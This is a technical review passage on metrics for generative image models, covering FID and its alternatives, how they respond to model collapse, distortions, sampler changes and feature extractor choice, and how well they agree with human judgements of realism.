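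The images lacked the fine detail the theory predicts, even when their FID from the limit was low. By round 8, images from the model with 10% fresh data had about half the high-frequency energy of real images, which measures sharp edges and fine texture. In theory, the leftover noise should have added high-frequency energy. Khelifa and colleagues attribute the loss to the learned sampler, whose smoothing accumulates over the rounds.

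FID can also fall because training continues. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies several models that learn from one another's output, reports FID ratios for GANs trained on MNIST over 50 rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's weights. In one panel the ratios fell and then levelled off, while in the other they rose. The paper suggests that reusing the weights may explain the initial fall, since a model that keeps its weights gets more training in every round, which can improve its images even as the training data get worse. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from scratch, but Khelifa and colleagues did not in their Fashion-MNIST experiment.

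### Artefacts, lost variety and copying

A rising FID does not show what has gone wrong. In experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, FID rose in two different situations. When a GAN trained on unfiltered samples from its predecessor, cross-hatched artefacts on the faces grew stronger with each round. When the sampler favoured typical, high-quality faces, image quality held up but the faces became more and more alike.

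Alemohammad and colleagues could separate the two cases because they also measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Both fell with unfiltered samples. When the sampler favoured typical images, precision rose and recall fell faster than it did with unfiltered samples.

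Methods that differ in precision and recall can also have similar FID. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports comparable FID for its method and one with higher recall but lower precision.

FID can improve while the samples lose variety. In Shi and colleagues' digit experiment, guidance steered the sampler towards clear examples of each digit. The digits became clearer and FID fell from 74.4 to 66.2, but the samples within each class soon became nearly identical.

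Shi and colleagues also found that models starting from 32,768 CIFAR-10 images produced new images at first, but after several rounds of training on generated data alone, the models could only reproduce their training images. The average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image fell almost exponentially. With a starting set of only 1,024 images, the model copied its training data from the first round.

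This change can have little effect on means and covariances. Shi and colleagues found that the total variance of the generated images fell only slightly over the rounds, while the average distance between nearest neighbours within the generated set collapsed within about ten rounds. The images had formed many small clusters that together still covered much of the original range. Total variance reflects only part of the covariance matrix, so its small drop doesn't prove that FD would have stayed low. FID did rise in their loops.

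Copying real images is harder to detect with FID than copying generated ones. A generator that picked real training images at random would score close to zero against the training set, apart from sampling error. In a loop with only generated data, the copied images have already drifted, so FID can rise, but a researcher still has to compare the generated images with that round's training set to tell whether the model has stopped producing anything new.

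Variance, the focus of the Gaussian theory of collapse, may be the wrong warning sign for large datasets. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that repeatedly fitting a Gaussian to samples from the previous fit eventually drives the variance to zero, even with unbiased sampling. But with 32,768 samples per round, the typical variance takes about 22,700 rounds to halve. Shi and colleagues observed copying within about ten rounds. The variance can fall much faster if the sampler favours typical outputs. For example, multiplying it by 0.7 each round leaves 17% of the original variance after five rounds.

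Tracking each class separately can miss losses within a class. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained Fashion-MNIST generators over six rounds on small pools of real and generated images, adding noise to the generated images before retraining. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The noise had pushed images of garments across the classifier's boundary into the bag class and moved bags away from the centre of that class. The average of a feature that responds to bags could stay level for the same reason.

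## Controlled changes to images and samplers: what moves the score

Recursive training changes the sharpness, variety and originality of a model's images at once, so a rising score rarely has one clear cause. It is easier to learn what affects a distance by changing one thing, such as the choice of images or the number of denoising steps, and measuring again. Researchers have done this mainly for FID and its kernel-based alternatives, not for the chi-squared proxy.

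### Matching classes without improving images

FID uses the features that a classifier, Inception-v3, computes one step before its class scores. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) asked how far FID would fall if they matched the predicted classes of generated images to those of real images without altering the images themselves. One of their test cases was StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the face photographs in the FFHQ dataset. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the classifier assigns these photographs to classes such as "bow tie", "seat belt" and "mortarboard".

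In one experiment, researchers counted how many of 50,000 real photographs fell into each class, then sampled from the generator and discarded any image whose class had already reached its count among the photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, and it fell by 8% to 11% on four other datasets.

In a stronger version, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave each of 250,000 generated face images a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images with probabilities proportional to the weights. They repeated this for the other datasets, with a smaller pool for dogs. They also computed a Fréchet distance on features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's classes.

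| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, reweighted images | Change in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −5% |

The reweighted images looked much like the random ones, even though FID fell by 60%, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Visible flaws were about as common in the images with the largest weights as in those with the smallest. KID also fell by at least 87% on every dataset, although nobody had optimised it, so replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance does not help if the features stay the same.

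A training method can accidentally have an effect similar to this deliberate reweighting of images. Projected FastGAN's discriminator is built on a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces, at settings where the two had similar FID. They found that Projected FastGAN produced more distorted faces and had a much higher CLIP distance. They suspect that the pretrained network leaks information about ImageNet classes to the generator.

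They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, and see the main danger in comparing different architectures or training methods. That is fairly good news for measuring drift, which often means following one model over time. FID would no longer be dependable for this if a developer began to filter the training images with an ImageNet classifier halfway through. Khelifa and colleagues train the classifier for their chi-squared proxy on the dataset they study, which avoids the mismatch between faces and seat belts.

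### Features that are not Gaussian

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Inception features follow a Gaussian distribution, using 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Mardia's skewness test, Mardia's kurtosis test and the Henze–Zirkler test all rejected a Gaussian distribution, with p-values of zero to machine precision.

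Non-normal features are expected, because a good classifier gathers the images of each class into a cluster, and a Gaussian has only one cluster. *TREND* (2021) adds that the network sets negative values to zero, which cuts off the left side of each feature's distribution. The problem extends beyond COCO and beyond photographs. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that Inception outputs for CIFAR-10 and MNIST are highly non-normal. *Beyond FVD* (2024) found the same for features from the video network I3D on all eleven datasets studied, while simulated Gaussian data passed the normality tests.

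With 30,000 images, a test can reject normality because of a trivial departure, so the p-values alone do not show that the problem is serious, but the size of the departure does. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) reports a kurtosis statistic 19,023 standard deviations from its expected value. This implies that the images' squared distances from the mean, in units of the fitted covariance, have a standard deviation of about 800 around their average of 2,048, compared with 64 for a Gaussian. Some images therefore lie much further from the mean than they would under a Gaussian, and others much closer.

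The chi-squared proxy is more vulnerable to this than the Fréchet distance, because it takes the exponential of differences between such squared distances. Gelbrich's lower bound holds for any shape of distribution, so FID's main weakness is that it can miss differences that don't change the mean or covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) constructed a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images. With 25,000 vectors in each set, its FID from the real features was 2.00, compared with 1.99 for a second set of real features.

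### Distortions that improve FID

Jayasumana and colleagues also tested how FID responds to damaged images. They encoded images from Muse, a text-to-image model, as grids of tokens, which are entries from a fixed visual vocabulary. They then gave each token a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and decoded the grids back into images. The damage was easy to see, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when they distorted the COCO photographs and compared them with the clean originals.

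The type of damage matters. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises steadily with blur and noise. Improvements to images can also raise FID. Muse refines an image over several iterations, and FID got worse over those iterations even as the images became visibly better.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed an alternative, CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy), which applies KID's formula to CLIP features but with a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where x and y are feature vectors and σ = 10. They multiply the result by 1,000. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190 when a fifth of the tokens were random, and fell with each round of refinement.

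CMMD replaces both the features and the distance used in FID, so these results alone don't show which change helped. KID replaces only the distance. When Jayasumana and colleagues stopped Muse's refinement early, FID and KID both improved, while CMMD got worse, in agreement with human raters. CMMD's advantage over FID therefore probably comes mostly from the CLIP features.

In theory, a Gaussian kernel responds to every difference between two distributions, whereas KID's kernel stops at third moments. In practice, the choice of σ removes most of this advantage. CLIP feature vectors have length 1, so expanding the kernel gives

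CMMD ≈ 9.9‖Δm‖² + 0.05‖ΔM₂‖² + …,

where Δm is the difference between the mean features and ΔM₂ the difference between the matrices of second moments. For vectors of length 1, ‖ΔM₂‖² can't exceed 2, so the second term is at most 0.1, and the later terms are negligible. CMMD is therefore close to ten times the squared distance between two mean vectors. It can still register a loss of variety, because the mean of unit vectors becomes longer as they become more alike. A change in which features vary together hardly affects it unless the mean moves too.

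Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured such blind spots on real features. They drew two samples from the same dataset and changed one in a known way. They then randomly reassigned items between the samples hundreds of times to see whether the distance before reassignment was unusually large. One change rotated the features around their mean, which alters their correlations but not their mean or total variance. The table shows how many of 20 runs detected each change in Inception features, with 780 images per set for the kernel metrics and 390 for the Fréchet distance.

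| Change | Gaussian kernel | KID's kernel | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift of the mean | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Contraction by 10% | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| Small rotation | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The Fréchet distance detected the rotation far more often than either kernel, even with half as many images. With 10,000 images per set, the Gaussian kernel detected it in every run, but KID's kernel in only 2 of 10. This Gaussian kernel's width was the median distance between feature vectors. CMMD's σ is five times the largest possible distance between CLIP vectors, so CMMD is probably even less sensitive to rotations.

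*M3-Score* (2026) notes that CLIP was trained on natural images and lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy in medical scans.

### More denoising steps, six reference sets

A change to the sampler can raise the score for one reference set and lower it for another. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, to generate one image for each reference image in six reference sets. It repeated this with 15 to 50 denoising steps, in increments of 5, keeping the random seed for each prompt fixed. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image, and they generally improved ImageReward, an automatic score of image quality.

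| Reference set | Contents | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | faces | −2.36 | 1,220 | improves |
| FFHQ | faces | −2.48 | 1,243 | improves |
| MJHQ-30K | images made with Midjourney | −2.74 | 1,341 | nearly flat |
| COCO | everyday scenes | −2.67 | 1,337 | worsens |
| ImageNet | 1,000 object classes | −2.68 | 1,431 | worsens |
| Flickr30K | everyday scenes | −2.80 | 1,341 | worsens |

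Density here is the average of −log d, where d is the distance from a reference image to its 80th nearest neighbour in feature space. This distance is typically about 10.6 for CelebA-HQ and 16.4 for Flickr30K. Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread over. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, so it equals the number of directions if the features vary equally in all of them.

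Lee and Pak fitted a line to each set's scores and tested whether density or effective rank could explain why the slopes differed. They then repeated the test with KID and FD-DINOv2, measuring density and effective rank in each metric's feature space.

| Score | Compared with | Slope variation explained by density | By effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | number of steps | 71% | 66% |
| FID | ImageReward | 55% | 53% |
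| KID | number of steps | 76% | 60% |
| FD-DINOv2 | number of steps | 83% | 84% |

The repeats are good evidence that the dependence on the reference set extends beyond Inception features and the Fréchet distance. The evidence that density or rank causes it is much weaker, because there are only six reference sets and most of the pattern comes from the contrast between the two face sets and the rest. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, so if density were the cause, its FID should have worsened more than theirs, but it barely changed. MJHQ-30K also has the same effective rank as Flickr30K, where FID did worsen.

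Lee and Pak's theoretical model doesn't explain the reversal either. In the model, the real features vary equally in r of D directions, and the generator adds independent noise of variance λ² in all D. For small λ, the Fréchet distance is about (D − r)λ². A higher rank r makes the score less sensitive to noise, but less noise always improves the score. Lee and Pak acknowledge that they would need a richer model.

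The sweep has other limits. ImageReward is a network trained on human feedback, as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) describes, so it predicts people's preferences rather than measuring them. If it gives higher scores to tidy pictures of a single subject, it could rise for the same reason that FID gets worse. Lee and Pak swept only one generator with one sampler, and Stable Diffusion may be better at some of these subjects than others. The prompts also ranged from class names for ImageNet to human captions for COCO, so the six comparisons differ in more than the reference set.

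With other models, though, more sampling steps can lower FID. Chen compared images from a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with real CIFAR-10 images, using only 200 images per set. FID fell from 173.6 with 5 steps to 138.3 with 15 and 130.8 with 25, approaching the 121.0 measured between two sets of real images. This sweep started from far fewer steps, and the model was trained on the reference dataset, so extra steps could do more to bring its images closer to that dataset.

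### Splitting the distance by direction

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, looked for the cause of the reversal by dividing the Fréchet distance among directions in feature space. Let T(x) be the point to which the cheapest transport plan moves a real feature vector x, so that FD is the average squared length of these moves. For a direction w of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared movement along w:

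FD(w) = E[(wᵀ(x − T(x)))²].

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a move is the sum of its squared components along any complete set of perpendicular directions. The same holds for the averages, so the directional distances sum exactly to FD.

The shares of FD depend on which directions a researcher chooses. In the earlier example of a generator that ties wheels to sky, FD is about 1.17. The direction in which both features rise together contributes 0.17, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls contributes 1. If we use the wheels and sky axes instead, each contributes about 0.59, even though each feature has exactly the right mean and variance. A large share therefore doesn't prove that a feature is wrong on its own.

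Lee and Kim chose directions that concentrate as much of the distance as possible. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps had an FID of 14.6 against COCO. The top direction accounted for 24% of that, or about 3.5, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

To find out what the top direction meant, they wrote pairs of opposing descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, CLIP ranked the COCO photographs by how closely they matched one description rather than the other. The difference between the average Inception features of the top and bottom tenths gave the concept's direction. The top direction was best described as simplicity of composition, since the generated images tended to show fewer objects and less clutter than COCO's photographs.

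This direction also accounted for 66% of the rise in FID as the number of steps increased from 15 to 50. With more steps, the average generated image moved further towards simple compositions and away from COCO. The combined contribution of the roughly 440 leading directions to FID rose by 1.62 times the net increase. The remaining directions partly offset this because the generated variance in them shrank by about 1.5%.

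The finding is convincing as a description of geometry, but less convincing as a claim about one visual property. A difference between two means always lies along a single direction, however many properties contribute to it, and here the top direction almost coincides with that difference. When Lee and Kim measured the simplicity direction separately, it accounted for only 10.9% of FID and about two-fifths of the rise. They repeated the 50-step analysis with DINOv2 features, and the top direction accounted for 14% of the distance and again pointed towards simpler compositions.

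The same analysis explains the differences among the six reference sets better than density does. Adding steps moved the average generated features in a similar direction in all six comparisons. If the gap between the generated and real means is δ and extra steps add a movement v, the squared gap changes by 2δᵀv + ‖v‖². For small v, the gap grows if v points away from the real mean and shrinks if v points towards it. On COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K, the movement was away from the reference along its top direction, though on MJHQ-30K a drop in the other directions cancelled the rise. On the face sets, the movement was towards the reference. This is not independent confirmation, because Lee and Kim used the same generator, sampler and reference sets as Lee and Pak, and the two papers share an author.

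Lee and Kim also applied the method to video and proteins. The Fréchet video distance usually uses features from I3D, an action-recognition network, and barely increases when a video flickers. They blurred each frame of real clips differently and measured the share of the resulting distance that lay along the direction most closely tied to flicker. That share was 2% with I3D features and 47% with features from VideoMAE-v2, another video network.

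For proteins, one direction accounted for 66% of the distance between generated and natural structures. This direction was linked to structures that were too regular, with too few irregular coils. The contrast between alpha helices and beta sheets accounted for only 5.5%, although 58% of the generated proteins had no beta sheet. These labels are rough because the directions for helices, sheets and coils overlap heavily in the feature space.

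### Quality, coverage, precision and recall

FID can worsen as images improve because it compares two distributions, so it depends on coverage (how much of the reference set's variety the generator reproduces) as well as image quality. If COCO is full of cluttered scenes and a sampler produces increasingly tidy pictures, its output is drifting away from COCO. The rise in FID correctly reflects that drift and is misleading only when read as a measure of image quality.

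One of Chen's experiments separates the two questions using truncation, which restricts a GAN's random input to more typical values and gives cleaner but less varied images. Chen truncated the input to a face generator by increasing amounts and compared the results with untruncated images from the same generator, so any difference beyond sampling error came from the truncation.

| Truncation setting | FID | Precision | Recall |
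|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 5.97 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 22.13 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 57.89 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

FID rose with the drift, as it should. This defense of FID is weaker for damaged images. Random tokens do not make Muse's pictures more like photographs in any useful sense, and the distorted COCO photographs had lost only fidelity. Reweighting StyleGAN2's images brought their proportions of bow ties and seat belts closer to those in real images, so the lower FID was accurate, but few people would care about that improvement.

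Precision and recall are the usual way to separate quality from coverage, and Alemohammad and colleagues used them to tell artefacts from lost variety. In the common version, each real image's feature vector is the centre of a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that repeats one realistic image has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0.

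Precision and recall can distinguish changes that FID combines into one score. Chen varied the strength of guidance, which pushes samples towards their prompt or class, in an image model trained on ImageNet. FID was lowest at a strength of 2 and rose at both lower and higher strengths. At a strength of 1, average recall was 0.75, but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65, so many images fell outside the range of the real ones. At 8, precision rose as high as 0.89, but recall fell as low as 0.025 because the images had become too alike.

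Lee and Pak also used precision and recall to interpret their sweep. On the two face sets, a linear fit on precision explained at least 95% of the variation in FID. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, a fit on recall explained 83% to 95%, more than precision did. This suggests that FID mostly follows image quality on a narrow reference set and coverage on a broad one. However, each figure comes from only eight points in a single sweep, in which precision and recall could both change with the number of steps.

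Precision and recall are subject to the weaknesses of the feature extractor, and recall can miss a loss of coverage that FID detects. Chen removed two of the ten classes from a sample of 200 CIFAR-10 images and compared the result with a complete sample. A test based on FID detected the loss in 93% of trials, and one based on recall detected it in 10%. When Chen instead moved all the features 5% closer to their mean, the recall test detected the change in 68% of trials and the FID test in 8%.

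## Comparing feature extractors with one another and with human judgement

Every measure discussed so far misses changes that the feature extractor discards, and what it discards depends largely on its training.

### How training shapes the features

An ImageNet classifier such as Inception-v3 mainly keeps the information that separates its classes. Other networks learn from tasks that need no class labels. DINOv2 learns to predict its output for one view of an image from its output for another view. CLIP learns from captions, so its features favour what people mention in captions. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in missing patches of an image, which requires information about texture and fine detail.

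Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, measured such differences on faces. They generated 1,427 faces with short hair, light skin and no accessories, then made copies that each changed one attribute, such as adding a hat, longer hair or wrinkles. From these pairs they built sets that differed only in how common the attribute was, and computed the Fréchet distance (FD) between the sets in six feature spaces. They also blurred real photographs, one region at a time.

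With Inception features, hats raised the distance more than any other attribute, while wrinkles, frowns, chubbier faces and blurred eyes barely changed it. SwAV, a network trained on ImageNet's images without their labels, was just as sensitive to hats, so the training images matter as well as the labels.

Networks trained on faces were also insensitive to some changes. FairFace, which classifies race, age and gender, responded strongly to hair length, probably because hair length helps to predict gender, but hardly responded to blurred eyes, noses or mouths. A face-recognition network, which matches photos of the same person whatever their haircut, responded to all three kinds of blur and much less to hair. Some edits changed other features too (adding glasses also added wrinkles), and the networks differed in architecture, so small differences between their responses mean little.

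The choice of features changed which generator scored better. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 3.1, against 10.0 for a latent diffusion model (LDM). With face-recognition features, StyleGAN2 scored 17.8 and the LDM 6.9. StyleGAN2's recall with those features was only 3.5%, which suggests that its faces covered too few identities.

The chi-squared proxy may have blind spots like FairFace's, because it also relies on a classifier trained on the right kind of image. A Fashion-MNIST classifier is trained to tell coats from bags, and a blurred coat is still a coat. Training therefore doesn't require the classifier to keep the information that would reveal the blur, although loss of sharpness was one of the first signs of collapse in the experiment by Khelifa and colleagues.

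The features may still carry information that the classifier does not need to separate its ten classes. They usually have many more dimensions than that task requires, and training does not necessarily remove the extra information. A researcher can check this by blurring real images, or removing some of the designs within one class, and seeing whether the proxy rises above its null value.

### A thousand people judge 41 models

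Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the foundational human study of feature extractors in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated images with 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces or LSUN-Bedroom photographs, and paid 1,036 people to judge whether images were real or generated. At least 25 people judged each model's images.

Each participant saw images from a single model, mixed half and half with real training images. They practised on 40 images, then judged another 200 without a time limit, and learned the right answer after each one. The human error rate is the share of the 200 they got wrong, so 50% would mean they did no better than guessing. The best models reached 44% on CIFAR-10, 39% on bedrooms, 33% on ImageNet and 30% on faces.

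The error rate measures how hard it is to tell two kinds of image apart, which is not quite the same as realism. Participants mistook 14.5% of the real ImageNet photographs for fakes when the other images came from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and 32.9% when the other images came from a more convincing diffusion model, although the photographs were drawn from the same pool.

A useful distance should fall as the error rate rises, so the ideal correlation is −1. The table shows correlations calculated from the scores and error rates that Stein and colleagues list for each model.

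| Dataset | Models | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| FFHQ | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

FID and FD-DINOv2 both follow human judgement well on CIFAR-10, where the models range from very poor to excellent. On ImageNet and bedrooms, only FD-DINOv2 does. FID's positive correlation with human error rate on ImageNet comes from one model, a strongly guided version of the diffusion model DiT, which had the highest error rate and the worst FID. Without that model, FID's correlation is −0.03 and FD-DINOv2's is −0.75, so FID is almost unrelated to realism among the remaining models, rather than inversely related to it.

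Pairs of models with nearly the same FID show how large the disagreement can be:

| Dataset | Model | Type | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15% |
| ImageNet | DiT | diffusion | 2.80 | 79 | 29% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 60 | 39% |
| FFHQ | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 592 | 12% |
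| FFHQ | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 436 | 26% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that Inception features are unfair to diffusion models. Diffusion models had significantly higher human error rates than every other type of model on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, yet GANs often had lower FIDs. On faces, where only one of the nine models was a diffusion model, diffusion models and GANs had similar error rates.

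Part of the unfairness probably comes from Projected GAN's ImageNet-pretrained discriminator rather than from a general difference between GANs and diffusion models. Removing the two Projected GANs from the bedroom models strengthens FID's correlation with the error rate from −0.13 to −0.63, though only six models remain.

Stein and colleagues also tested seven other networks. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and more classes, had similar problems to Inception, so a better classifier isn't enough to fix them. SwAV, which earlier researchers had proposed as a replacement, also matched human judgements poorly. DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP did far better. DreamSim, which combines networks fine-tuned on human similarity judgements, did well except on ImageNet.

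By contrast, the choice of formula hardly affected the ranking of the models. For any given network, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to unlimited samples and the kernel distance behind KID all gave almost the same order.

Network size matters too. The smallest version of DINOv2 agreed less well with people than the larger ones, and small versions of CLIP did much worse than large ones on ImageNet. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP for faces because it responded to every attribute and every blurred region they tried. However, they used one of these small versions, and a network can respond to many kinds of change while still weighing them differently from a person.

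### Evidence in Inception's favour

FID agreed with people slightly better than FD-DINOv2 on faces, but one model accounts for most of that advantage. Efficient-VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, had an FID of 34.9, while no other face model exceeded 9.1, and participants misjudged its images only 9% of the time. Without it, the correlations are −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for FD-DINOv2. Both are weak, and with eight models the difference could easily be due to chance.

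In *Anomaly Score*, Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023) found a larger advantage for Inception. They reused the human error rates for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FFHQ, but pooled the models from all three datasets and used 10,000 generated images per model. The correlation between Fréchet distance and error rate was −0.71 with Inception features and −0.54 with DINOv2 features.

The same score means different things on different datasets, which pooling ignores. StyleGAN-XL has an FD-DINOv2 of 205 on CIFAR-10 and 215 on ImageNet, but its error rates are 40% and 15%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so flaws are harder to spot. Inception's advantage also disappears with larger samples. Pooling the scores that Stein and colleagues computed from 50,000 images, for all 33 models on these three datasets, gives about −0.56 for both networks. Hwang and colleagues themselves mainly used DINOv2, because Inception does poorly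 on ImageNet.

A small study of music agrees with the main results on images. Gui and colleagues asked ten listeners to rate the acoustic and musical quality of 300 ten-second excerpts, half of them from music generators, and computed a separate Fréchet distance for each excerpt. Distances based on VGGish, an audio classifier often used for this purpose, did not correlate well with either rating. Distances based on CLAP, a family of networks trained to match sounds with text, correlated best with both.

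VGGish also seems to be especially sensitive to bagpipes, similar to the earlier example of the hat. In one comparison, four of the five excerpts with the largest VGGish distances were bagpipe music. Another classifier trained on the same task recognised bagpipes with the highest precision of its 527 classes.

### Why raw distances cannot be compared across extractors

FD-DINOv2 scores are often in the hundreds while FIDs are below ten, but this doesn't mean that DINOv2 detects larger differences. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of about 100 million freely licensed images, reports a comparison of 50,000 real test images with the full test set of one million. Both sets came from the same source, yet the distance was 7.44 with DINOv2 features and 0.68 with Inception features.

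Most of this gap comes from feature scale. The difference between the means contributed 0.040 to the DINOv2 distance and 0.004 to the Inception distance. For a random sample, that contribution is roughly the total variance of the features divided by the sample size. DINOv2's 1,024 features therefore have a total variance of about 2,000, compared with about 200 for Inception's 2,048 features.

Spreading the same variance over more directions also raises the null value. Raw chi-squared values from different classifiers aren't comparable either, because they can grow exponentially with the number of features.

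Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, measured the problem on microscope images of tissue, using Inception and five networks trained for pathology. They split an archive of breast-tissue slides into two halves and computed the distance between them, with 25,000 image tiles on each side. They call this distance the floor, and it serves as an empirical null value because both halves come from the same archive. They then computed the distance between the archive and slides from a public cancer collection, and divided it by the floor.

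| Extractor | Features | Floor | Distance between collections ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CONCH | 512 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 1,536 | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,536 | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 1,280 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

The floors differ by a factor of thirty and don't track the number of features. The raw distance between the collections (the product of the last two columns) is about 98 for Phikon-v2 and 1,330 for Virchow2, but relative to each extractor's floor, the shift is twice as large for Phikon-v2 as for Virchow2.

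Dividing by the floor reduced the spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of the six distances between collections from 0.99 to 0.42. For comparisons within the archive, the spread fell from 1.19 to 0.13, but a large drop was almost guaranteed because the floor is itself a comparison within the archive. Subtracting the floor instead removed only 2% to 3% of the spread, because it leaves each distance on its own scale.

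The ratio removes the effect of scale but not of dimension. Suppose one extractor produces 500 features and another produces 1,500, all independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Two collections differ only in their means, with a true distance of 50 in both feature spaces. With 25,000 images per side, the null values are about 5 and 45, so the measured distances are about 55 and 95 and the ratios about 11 and 2. Bhat and colleagues describe UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow2 as less sensitive to differences between collections, but those networks may instead spread their variance over more directions.

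The ratio also rises with the sample size, because the null value shrinks while the true distance stays the same, so it means little unless the sample size is reported too. Kabra and Balakrishnan avoided much of this problem by using a known change as the unit. They divided the distance for each blurred region by the distance for completely blurred photographs. Other researchers average normalised distances over several extractors.

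### Domain-specific networks and variants of DINOv2

Normalising the distances doesn't make the extractors agree. Bhat and colleagues compared two generators of tissue images, PixCell-256 and CytoSyn, with the real images in their archive. CytoSyn was closer to the real images with all five pathology networks. Its ratio was 1.42 with CONCH and 2.89 with Phikon-v2, compared with 2.52 and 2.97 for PixCell-256. With Inception, PixCell-256 was slightly closer, at 1.96 compared with 2.14 for CytoSyn.

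The specialised networks also have weaknesses, such as low sensitivity to blur relative to other kinds of damage. Bhat and colleagues applied 25 kinds of damage to the tiles and, for each network, scaled the resulting changes in distance from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. Blur scored 0.42 with Inception, 0.22 with CONCH and at most 0.13 with the other four pathology networks. Inception might therefore be better for detecting the loss of sharpness that can accompany model collapse.

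Two pathologists ranked altered versions of an image by their similarity to the original. Their rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.96 with the distances from each of the three networks reported, including Inception, so the test gives no reason to prefer one network over another. It covered differences in staining, focus and compression in individual images, but included no generated images. The lead authors work for a company whose compression software was part of the comparison, although that has little bearing on the differences between networks.

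Another problem is that an extractor may have trained on images used in the evaluation. Phikon-v2 had trained on the public cancer collection, so Bhat and colleagues used their own archive as the main reference. Chandrasegaran and colleagues warn that DINOv2 may have trained on some of their test images.

Even "DINOv2" can mean several extractors. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared four network sizes, each with and without registers, which are extra inputs that reduce unusually large values in the network's feature maps. Registers narrowed the range of the features and lowered every FD-DINOv2 score for the same images in the three smaller sizes, but made little difference in the largest.

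The eight versions mostly agreed on the relative quality of five image generators. The average correlation between two versions' scores was 0.847, with a set of real images included as a sixth point. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.77 between two versions. For comparison, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of five gives a rank correlation of 0.80 with the original.

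This agreement is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to decide between close competitors, and five generators are too few to estimate it precisely. FD-DINOv2 usually uses the large version of DINOv2 without registers, which Stein and colleagues tested against human judgement. Chandrasegaran and colleagues leave a human study of the versions with registers to future work.

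### What human raters miss

People are good at judging whether a single image looks real, but they can't see what a generator never produces. If a model trained on ImageNet stopped producing half of the dog breeds, a participant who saw 100 of its images probably wouldn't notice. A generator that copied random training images would reach the ideal error rate of 50%. Stein and colleagues deliberately limited their experiment to realism for this reason, and found that most of their CIFAR-10 models reproduced some training images.

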